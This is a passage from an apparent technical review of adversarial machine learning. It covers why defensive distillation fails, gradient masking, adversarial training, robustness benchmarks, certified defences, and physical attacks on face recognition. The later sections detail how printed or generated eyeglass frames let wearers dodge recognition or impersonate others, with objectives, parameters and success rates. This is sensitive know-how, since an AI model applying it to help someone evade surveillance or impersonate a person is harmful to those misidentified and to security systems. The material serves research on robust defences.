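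### Why the earlier attacks failed

The protection came from the change of temperature between steps 3 and 4. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, which at $T = 100$ requires logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At $T = 1$, the softmax no longer divides these logits by 100, so it gives practically all the probability to one class.

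Multiplying the weights and bias of the four-pixel classifier by 100 has the same effect. The margin rises from 0.45 to 45, but the boundary stays 0.09 away from the image. In 32-bit floating point, $p_A$ rounds to 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so the input gradient becomes zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. A change as small as before would still fool the classifier.

L-BFGS also failed, for a slightly different reason. It minimises the loss for the target class, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the target's logit should be close to $-1$ when the target is unlikely. But Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient was zero, which stopped the search. Presumably the program computed the target's probability before taking the logarithm. A probability of $e^{-150}$ rounds to zero in 32 bits, which makes the gradient zero too. Computing the loss directly from the logits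 avoids this, so part of the defence's success may have depended on how people had written their software. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner either divided the logits by $T$ or replaced the loss with their logit penalty.

The JSMA attack, which changes pixels in pairs, suffers from the same rounding when it uses probabilities. The version that uses logits has usable gradients, but even on ordinary networks it gives too much weight to classes with no chance of being predicted. Distillation enlarges all changes in the logits, including those for these classes, until JSMA rejects pixels that would have helped the attack.

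Dividing the logits by $T$ restores the gradients FGSM needs, which would make the attack fully effective again in the four-pixel example. On real distilled networks, however, the defence still held against FGSM after the division, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

### Breaking it directly and by transfer

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation with small changes to JSMA. They divided the logits by $T$ before computing probabilities, and picked one pixel at a time with a simpler score. At $T = 100$, the modified attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels. The distilled network was therefore no harder to fool, although the comparison is a little unfair because they designed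 the changes for distilled networks.

The three attacks in their longer paper needed no repair, because the penalty on logits never passes through the softmax. All three succeeded on 100% of the images, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 alike. These are the average distances for randomly chosen targets:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
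| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is fair for MNIST but somewhat too strong for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L-infinity distances. Even so, the L-infinity distance of 0.023 is only about six grey levels, so the attacker still did not need to make obvious changes.

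The more robust a network is, the farther an input should be from its nearest adversarial example. To test whether raising the distillation temperature increases this distance, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original work on distillation, but the mean distance found by their L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature ($-0.05$). Higher temperatures made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples farther away.

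In their second attack on defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and submitted them to the distilled one, so they did not need the distilled network's gradients. When they required a logit lead of $\kappa = 40$, all of the examples transferred. A lead of about 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer harder, but an attacker could overcome this by accepting a somewhat larger perturbation.

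Carlini and Wagner concluded from this that anyone proposing a defence should attack the defended network directly with a strong attack and check that high-confidence examples from an undefended network do not transfer to it. In the shorter paper they also recommend finding out why an attack fails, because the reason may be superficial. This advice is probably more useful than the two tests.

### Gradient masking

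Distillation is the standard example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without moving the decision boundary. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

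The masking can arise in several ways, and each has a standard reply:

- The defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
- The defence is random, so that each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- The defence runs a long internal computation on each image, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through it.

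Masked gradients often produce results that should be impossible. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if transferred images fool a network more often than direct attacks of the same size, the direct attacks are failing for some technical reason. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as much damage as one that takes a single step. When the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, robust accuracy must fall to zero or near it. A defence that fails these checks has almost certainly been tested badly, though a weak defence can still pass them all.

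### Training on adversarial examples

The approach that has lasted is also the most obvious one: show the network adversarial examples during training, with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried it in 2013, but L-BFGS was too slow to use at every training step. FGSM made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images,

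$$\alpha\,\text{loss}(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x,y)),\; y\big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. They computed the perturbation afresh at each step, so the network always trained against attacks on its current weights.

For a linear classifier with two classes, one can write down exactly what this does. FGSM lowers the margin $m$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the second term is $\log(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - m})$. To reduce it, training has to find weights whose L1 norm is small compared with the margins they produce. An ordinary penalty on the L1 norm has a similar effect, but it keeps pulling on the weights however well the classifier is doing, whereas here the pressure fades once the margin is large. (The printed formula multiplies $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ by the label, $+1$ or $-1$. For one of the two classes, the perturbation would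 then help the classifier, so this must be a slip.)

On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly lowered the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network and a longer search for the best stopping point. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial image, it was still confident, giving the wrong label an average probability of 81.4%.

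Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on random noise of the same size would also protect a network against FGSM. They trained one network on images in which every pixel had moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, and another on images with uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. These networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, respectively, so the benefit of adversarial training came from the direction of the perturbation. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, so they give the network little to learn from.

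### Networks that withstand one step and fail against several

The test behind the 17.9% figure has a weakness, since it used the same single-step attack as the training. A network can lower its loss on FGSM images in two ways. It can move its decision boundary further from the training images, as intended, or it can bend its loss surface so that the single step no longer causes a misclassification.

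The one-pixel network from the discussion of FGSM, with margin $|v - 0.46| - 0.02$, has a surface bent in this way, so one large step skips the adversarial examples that small steps would find. If FGSM images were the only adversarial examples in the training data, the training loss would not reveal the problem.

Large networks do this in practice, often suddenly, and researchers call the collapse catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different perturbation limits and tested with AutoAttack:

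| Limit, in grey levels | FGSM training: clean accuracy | FGSM training: robust accuracy | N-FGSM training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.81% | 74.72% | 73.14% |
| 4 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 59.81% |
| 8 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 41.65% |
| 10 | not given | 0.00% | 22.50% |

FGSM training works well when perturbations are limited to 4 grey levels but gives no protection at 8. This collapse can't be detected from clean accuracy, since at 8 levels FGSM training had the highest clean accuracy of the four single-step methods compared. N-FGSM delays the collapse by adding random noise to the image before taking the step. Training with a simpler random start had also collapsed by 10 levels.

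N-FGSM training delays the collapse but does not rule it out. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, N-FGSM training reached 22.68% at 8 levels, close to the 23.78% from training on ten-step PGD images. At 32 levels, N-FGSM training scored 0.00% and PGD training scored 4.13%.

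Researchers still study single-step adversarial training because it needs much less computation than multi-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* adds a safeguard to a fast training recipe that collapses in about half of its runs. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.46 percentage points above the strongest published fast method. Four runs is a small sample, but if the collapse rate were still one half, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 6%. In the same benchmark, one multi-step method scored higher but needed several times as much computation.

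### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues replaced the mixed objective with a statement of what a robust network should achieve. For weights $\theta$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst that an attacker can do to one image. The outer minimum looks for weights that make this worst case as mild as possible, on average over the images. Each training step handles the two parts in turn:

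1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

In the min-max formulation of adversarial training, FGSM training approximates the inner maximum with a single step. Any attack gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so training against a weak attack minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Often the easiest way to reduce this underestimate is to make the attack perform worse. PGD is much harder to weaken in this way, though it can also miss the maximum.

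The result has held up well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD at 8 grey levels. In RobustBench's late-2020 listing, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only slightly lower, at 44.04%. Several newer defences in the same table did much worse, with robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

Most of the leading networks since then use some form of adversarial training. A common variant, TRADES, adds a setting that balances accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on attacked ones. All of these methods need extra computation during training to search for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation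 as an ordinary one.

### How researchers test a defence now

The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for one defence after studying how it works. Dividing a distilled network's logits by $T$ was an early example. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and skill, and two people attacking the same defence may get different results, so these attacks are a poor basis for ranking defences.

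RobustBench uses AutoAttack instead and limits the kinds of defence it admits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set three conditions in *RobustBench*: the network's gradients with respect to the image must in general be non-zero, classifying an image must involve no randomness, and it must not require an optimisation loop. These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of masking described above. The organisers argue that the excluded kinds of defence, except those with concrete provable guarantees, often only make gradient attacks harder, and that an automatic attack is reliable for the defences they admit. They also accept adaptive evaluations from outsiders and rank each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so that nobody can improve a network's rank by fitting its defence to AutoAttack.

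Adversarial purification, an important family of defences, passes the image through a generative model to try to remove the perturbation before an ordinary classifier processes it. The purification is usually random, so an attacker has to average gradients over many runs. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) compares defences on CIFAR-10 using adaptive white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. Under these attacks, a purification method from 2021 led to correct classification of 33.48% of images, compared with 63.38% for an adversarially trained network from the same year.

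FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attacks now have smaller roles in this system. FGSM is used mainly in training, as the basis of the fast methods. The Carlini-Wagner logit penalty is still used, but with other optimisers in place of the original. Bartoldson and colleagues run 40 steps of PGD on it to score hundreds of networks. This takes a fraction of the computation AutoAttack needs, and the resulting accuracies tend to be about one percentage point higher. Papers also test against a Carlini-Wagner attack, sometimes in a much reduced form. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* runs it for 30 steps under an L-infinity limit, while the original L2 attack ran for thousands.

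A defence that fails either attack is not robust, because the attack has found adversarial examples. Passing is much weaker evidence, since an attack can miss examples that exist. Distilled networks withstood FGSM, even with the logits rescaled, yet every image tested had an adversarial example close to it. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a far better test, but it is a fixed search that can run out of steps or stop in a local minimum, and it was not designed for the new defence. Even good attacks can overestimate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a single-step method with 51.31% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that AutoAttack accuracy is also an upper bound on robustness, since a stronger attack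 may yet appear.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the label. For the four-pixel classifier, the proof is that changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the margin by at most $9\varepsilon$, so the label cannot change for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.05.

For a network with several layers, one can compute the range of possible values at each layer in turn. In the one-pixel network at $v = 0.5$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the pixel lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and the margin between 0.01 and 0.03. The margin is always positive, which proves the label safe. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the lower end of the margin is $-0.01$ and the proof fails. In a deep network, the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful because the calculation includes combinations of extreme values that the units cannot reach at the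 same time. Researchers can train networks to keep the ranges narrow, but this usually makes the networks less accurate.

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It classifies many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if the network predicts one label with probability $p$ above one half under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in L2 distance can change the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, that distance is 0.32. In practice one estimates $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The share of test images with a correct and certified label is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while attacks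 give an upper bound that can be much higher.

### Current robust accuracy

These are the top entries in the RobustBench listing as of May 2026, with the best purely convolutional network for ImageNet added:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
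| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 59.68% | 78.62% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional | 58.48% | 78.02% |

For comparison, ordinarily trained networks in the same listing have a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and 76.52% on ImageNet, and a robust accuracy of 0.00% on both. The permitted change on ImageNet is half as large as on CIFAR-10, so the figures for the two datasets don't show which problem is harder.

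On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best score was 65.87% in late 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, and the 2024 network still led in 2026. (There is some doubt about second place. The listing gives 73.10% for a modified network called MeanSparse, while Bunzel gives it 75.28%, which would put it first.)

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from a generative model, whereas the standard training set has 50,000 images. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The network sorts 32-pixel images into ten classes and still fails on a quarter of them under attack. By their method of estimation, the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama took about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so the classifier needed at least 2.5% as much computation as a general language model.

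Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Papers on defences tend to understate this because they rarely report how accurate the network would have been without the defence. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a related design. On average, the robust networks lost 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all 30 of those networks had an exact match, whereas more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related design. The gaps are larger against the best ordinary classifiers of any design, at 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet, but part of each gap comes from the difference between older and newer designs.

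Robustness to small perturbations does not always carry over to natural disturbances. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under simulated heavy fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. The researchers add that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, so fog is an unfavourable case, but it is one that matters for networks used in cars.

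### What limits further gains

More training data and larger networks make classifiers more robust to attacks, with diminishing returns. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that a tenfold increase in training data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets resisted attacks better than others trained on much more data.

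Bartoldson and colleagues worked out the consequences for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas helped them find better designs, including a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, had 267 million weights and scored about a point less. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% regardless of the computation used, and that reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. These predictions extrapolate over nine orders of magnitude, so their details deserve little trust, but it seems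 safe to conclude that scaling up present methods will not be enough to reach 90%.

They then asked why the curve should level off below 100%. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it also misclassified without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these 2,629 images. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, the average human score is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

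By their criterion, 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the object in the official label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same class instead of the official one, because the attack had in effect changed the picture to show a different animal. The new label is arguably right, so such an image fails the last condition in the definition of an adversarial example, but the benchmark still counts it as an error. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

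Three labellers from the team that built the network are a weak basis for estimating human performance, and the match with the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. The main point does not depend on either. An attack of 8 grey levels on a robust network can change what such a small picture shows, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target. But these changes explain only a small part of the shortfall. Even on the images that passed the check, the network failed on one in five, while the people averaged 96.46% under the same generous assumption.

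Salvatore and colleagues adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with a probability above 90%, repeated this many times, and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer directions, but the most robust networks still had about 250. Most of the images that these networks classified as a cat or a truck looked like noise to a person. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the number of directions, so nobody yet knows whether doing so would make them more robust.

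## Attacks on face recognition

A face recognition system photographs people with a camera, so an attacker can usually change only their own appearance. The attacker may not know whom the system can recognise, and many systems can also return no match. The attacks described so far set pixel values directly and work with a fixed list of classes, so they need to be adapted for face recognition.

### Identification, verification and faces that match nobody

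*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) divides face recognition into identification and verification. Identification decides which of many people a face belongs to, as when an office door opens for any of fifty employees. Verification decides whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it.

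Identification is closed-set if the training photographs include everyone who will appear before the camera. The network then has one logit per person and works like any other image classifier. A camera in a railway station records thousands of people who aren't enrolled, so identification there must be open-set, with "no match" as a possible answer.

Open-set systems do without class logits. The network turns each photograph into a feature vector, and training moves the vectors of one person's photographs together and those of different people apart. The system keeps a gallery with at least one photograph of each enrolled person and compares feature vectors, often by their cosine similarity:

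$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Verification accepts a claimed identity if the similarity to that person's gallery photograph exceeds a threshold. Open-set identification finds the most similar photograph in the whole gallery and accepts the match only if their similarity exceeds the threshold. Enrolling a new employee takes one more gallery photograph and no retraining.

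Suppose feature vectors have only two entries, Anna's gallery photograph gives $(1, 0)$ and Ben's gives $(0, 1)$. Anna changes her appearance so that a new photograph of her gives $(0.8, 0.6)$. The new photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to her own gallery photograph and 0.6 to Ben's.

| Threshold | Verified as Anna | Verified as Ben | Open-set identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | yes | Anna |
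| 0.7 | yes | no | Anna |
| 0.9 | no | no | nobody |

At a threshold of 0.5, Anna could unlock Ben's phone, although an identification system would still recognise her as Anna. At 0.9, she would dodge recognition without being matched to anyone else. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

Before the recognition network runs, a face detector finds the face, and an alignment step rotates and scales it so that the eyes and other features sit in standard positions. Alignment improves accuracy considerably. Kilany and Mahfouz cite an increase from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, a well-known face network. Detection also narrows the set of valid inputs, because an image with every pixel value in $[0,1]$ still never reaches the recognition network if the detector finds no face in it.

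### Replacing the logits with a similarity

In a closed-set system, the attacker can use the loss exactly as before. Dodging means raising the loss for the attacker's own identity, and impersonation means lowering the loss for the target's. In an open-set system there is no logit to raise or lower. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, write the objectives in terms of a distance $d$ between feature vectors, such as one minus the cosine similarity:

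$$\text{dodging:}\quad \text{maximise } d\big(R(x + M\delta),\, R(x^*)\big),$$

$$\text{impersonation:}\quad \text{minimise } d\big(R(x + M\delta),\, R(x_t^*)\big).$$

Here $R(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, $x^*$ is a gallery photograph of the attacker and $x_t^*$ is one of the target. The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. Backpropagation works as usual, but starts from the similarity instead of the logits. The attacker can stop as soon as the similarity crosses the threshold, or continue past it for a safety margin, like the one $\kappa$ sets in the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

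This changes what the attacker needs to know. For verification, the attacker needs a photograph of the target instead of the set of classes, and it doesn't matter who else is enrolled. For open-set identification, the altered face must also be closer to the target than to everyone else in the gallery, which the attacker may be unable to check. Dodging is easier than in a closed-set system because the altered face doesn't have to match another person. Dodging is enough for someone who wants to avoid a watch list, but not for someone who must match an enrolled person to get through a door.

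### The printed eyeglasses of 2016

The best-known attack on face recognition targets closed-set identification. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) looked for changes to a person's appearance that would fool a network without attracting attention. They chose eyeglass frames because many people wear glasses and a wearer could plausibly deny any intent to fool the system.

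They assumed a white-box attacker who knew the architecture, the weights and the list of identities but could not tamper with the training data. In the physical tests, a valid input was a camera image of the wearer, after software had aligned the face and resized the image to 224 by 224 pixels. Only the front of the frames could change, about 6.5% of the image, or some 3,300 pixels. Within that area, changes could be any size, provided a printer could produce the colours. The restricted region and the need for a natural-looking object replaced the usual $L_p$ limit.

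Sharif and colleagues attacked three networks. Other researchers had trained the first, network A, on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. Sharif's team also needed networks that recognised people who could wear the glasses, so for networks B and C they kept the first 37 layers of A and trained a new final part on about 40 photographs per person. B recognised five people from the laboratory and five celebrities, with 97.43% accuracy on test photographs. C recognised 140 celebrities and three members of Sharif's team, with 96.75% accuracy.

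#### Digital results

In the digital tests, a computer drew the frames onto photographs. The attackers were 20 people on A and C and all ten on B, with three photographs of each person.

| Network | Identities | Dodging, frames only | Impersonation, frames only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,622 | 100% | 91.67% |
| B | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% |

Sharif and colleagues suggest that impersonation sometimes failed on A because other people's classes lay between the attacker and the target.

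Attacks that changed the whole face instead of the frames succeeded every time on A, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, over ten times as much, so such a small change could not be expected to survive being printed and worn. The frames allow much larger changes, which a camera can pick up.

#### An objective for something that has to be worn

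A wearer moves, and a printer and camera alter colours. The researchers therefore added several terms to the objective. For impersonating a target $t$, they minimised

$$\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x + r,\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r),$$

where $r$ is the pattern on the frames and $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker. For dodging, the first term becomes minus the loss for the attacker's own identity. The constants were $\kappa_1 = 0.15$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.25$.

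Summing over several photographs forces one pattern to work for slightly different poses. At each step, the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip. (The printed formula for the loss applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. With ten classes, this would confine the loss to values between 1.46 and 2.46, so it is probably a slip. The later paper describes the same attack as using ordinary cross-entropy.)

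$TV$ stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the pattern changes from one pixel to the next:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

A pixel with value 0.5 that has 0.8 below it and 0.9 to its right adds $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ to the total variation, while a pixel in a uniform patch adds nothing. A smooth pattern looks more natural, and cameras record it more faithfully than sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

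$NPS$ is the non-printability score. The researchers printed a palette of colours, photographed it and reduced the result to a set $P$ of 30 printable colours. The score of a pixel with colour $q$ is the product of its distances to all of them,

$$NPS(q) = \prod_{p \in P} |q - p|,$$

and the score of the pattern is the sum over its pixels. It is zero for any colour in $P$. With colour values between 0 and 1, however, a colour at a distance of 0.5 from all 30 printable ones scores only about $10^{-9}$. The term must therefore act mainly on extreme colours, which are far from nearly everything in the set. A separate correction dealt with colours that print inaccurately, by replacing each requested colour with the one whose printed version came closest to it.

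The search took up to 300 steps of gradient descent, or about four and a half hours on a laptop. Printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents.

#### Physical results

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs, and the percentages below are shares of those photographs. The last column includes only photographs in which the target's probability passed a threshold of 0.85 for B and 0.90 for C. With these thresholds, the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs.

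| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 2 | 97.22% | wearer 3 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| B | 3 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| C | 2 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 3 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, but the success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Sharif and colleagues say that a success rate of one in six may be enough against a face-recognition lock that allows unlimited attempts. This is true only if the lock has no confidence threshold, because neither of the two weak impersonations ever passed one.

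Wearer 3 could not dodge network B with the standard frames. He needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to dodge the network or to impersonate Clive Owen. He was the only person in B's training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network learned to associate glasses with him.

The experiment did not test ordinary frames for comparison. The control photographs showed the three wearers without the test frames, and the networks classified all of them correctly. When the researchers later added ordinary-looking frames digitally to photographs, two similar networks failed to recognise the person 7.81% and 26.87% of the time, before any training to correct this. Wearing frames of any kind may therefore explain some of the dodging results, though nowhere near 100%. Ordinary frames caused chosen impersonations in less than 1% of cases, so the successful impersonations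 must be due to the pattern on the test frames.

#### Without the weights, and without being detected

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial online service that they had trained on the same ten people as network B. The service returned the three most likely identities with confidence scores. A search that used only these answers achieved all four impersonations they tried in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. They altered only image files and did not test printed versions. Because they had supplied the identities themselves, the test did not cover an attacker who doesn't know which people the system recognizes.

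In a further digital test, they tried to stop the Viola-Jones face detector, an older method that does not use a deep network, from finding a face at all. L-BFGS found a suitable change for 19 of 20 photographs, but the changes were often conspicuous. After they added accessories such as a wig and a winter hat, L-BFGS succeeded on all 20 with much smaller changes to the pixels.

### Eyeglasses from a generative network

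A smooth, printable pattern does not necessarily look like real eyeglass frames. In their follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained a network to produce frames that resemble real designs and also fool a face-recognition network.

They started with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns 25 random numbers into a picture of frames, and a discriminator tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The real examples came from 8,340 photographs of glasses, whose colours and textures the researchers transferred to frames of one fixed shape. (Everything in this approach is "adversarial", but the word in "generative adversarial network" refers to the contest between generator and discriminator.)

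The attack then continues training the generator with two gradients. One raises the discriminator's realism score for the frames, and the other makes the frames more effective against the face network. The program scales the gradients to the same length and adds them, giving three quarters of the weight to fooling the face network. For impersonation, the second gradient increases the target's probability $p_t$ minus the sum of all the other probabilities, which equals $2p_t - 1$ because probabilities add up to 1.

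Penalties that depend directly on probabilities had done badly in Carlini and Wagner's tests, but Sharif and colleagues found that training converged faster with this one than with the Carlini-Wagner penalty. Scaling the gradients to equal length probably explains the difference, because it stops the other gradient from outweighing the tiny one that an unlikely target produces.

#### What improved

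The same three researchers wore the new frames, this time against four networks. Two were built on the VGG design used in 2016 and two on OpenFace, a much smaller network for mobile devices. One network of each design recognised 10 people and the other 143. To prepare for different poses, the researchers tracked green markers on 3D-printed glasses and fitted each generated pattern to the angle of the head. They evaluated the attack on video frames, about 75 per attempt, and repeated the attempts with the 2016 method:

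| Average over 12 attempts | 2016 method | Generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 67% | 97% |
| Impersonation | 31% | 68% |

The reported impersonation figures favour the new method because they leave out failed targets. When an impersonation failed, mainly because the pattern contained colours too extreme to print, the researchers picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to get the twelve reported successes. If each abandoned target counts as zero, the average success rate for the generated eyeglass frames falls from 68% to about 37%. On the reported targets, about 37% of video frames also passed the confidence threshold. This figure is more relevant to a system that uses such a threshold.

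The 2016 experiments kept the lighting constant, but the researchers now varied it from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop, and modelled its effect on the printed colours during training. Dodging still succeeded in 96% of the video frames and impersonation in 61%. Without the lighting model, one wearer's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. On the VGG networks, each degree the wearer turned their head sideways or tilted it up or down lowered the odds of success by about 6%.

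One pattern can also work for several people. The researchers trained generators on photographs of 100 people and selected ten pairs of frames from their output. In digital tests, these ten pairs together allowed 92% of the remaining people to dodge the larger VGG network and 94% to dodge the larger OpenFace network.

### Varying what the attacker knows

Both eyeglass studies mostly assumed that the attacker knew everything about the network. Tong and colleagues measured how much that assumption matters. They attacked five closed-set networks, each trained to recognise the same 100 people, and tested one photograph per person. They compared four kinds of change: PGD over the whole image with a limit of 8 grey levels, eyeglass frames, rectangular stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask with a coarse grid of colours that someone could reproduce on cloth.

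An attacker without full knowledge trained a substitute and relied on transfer. Averaging the results over the five networks gives these dodging rates:

| Attacker's knowledge | PGD | Eyeglass frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
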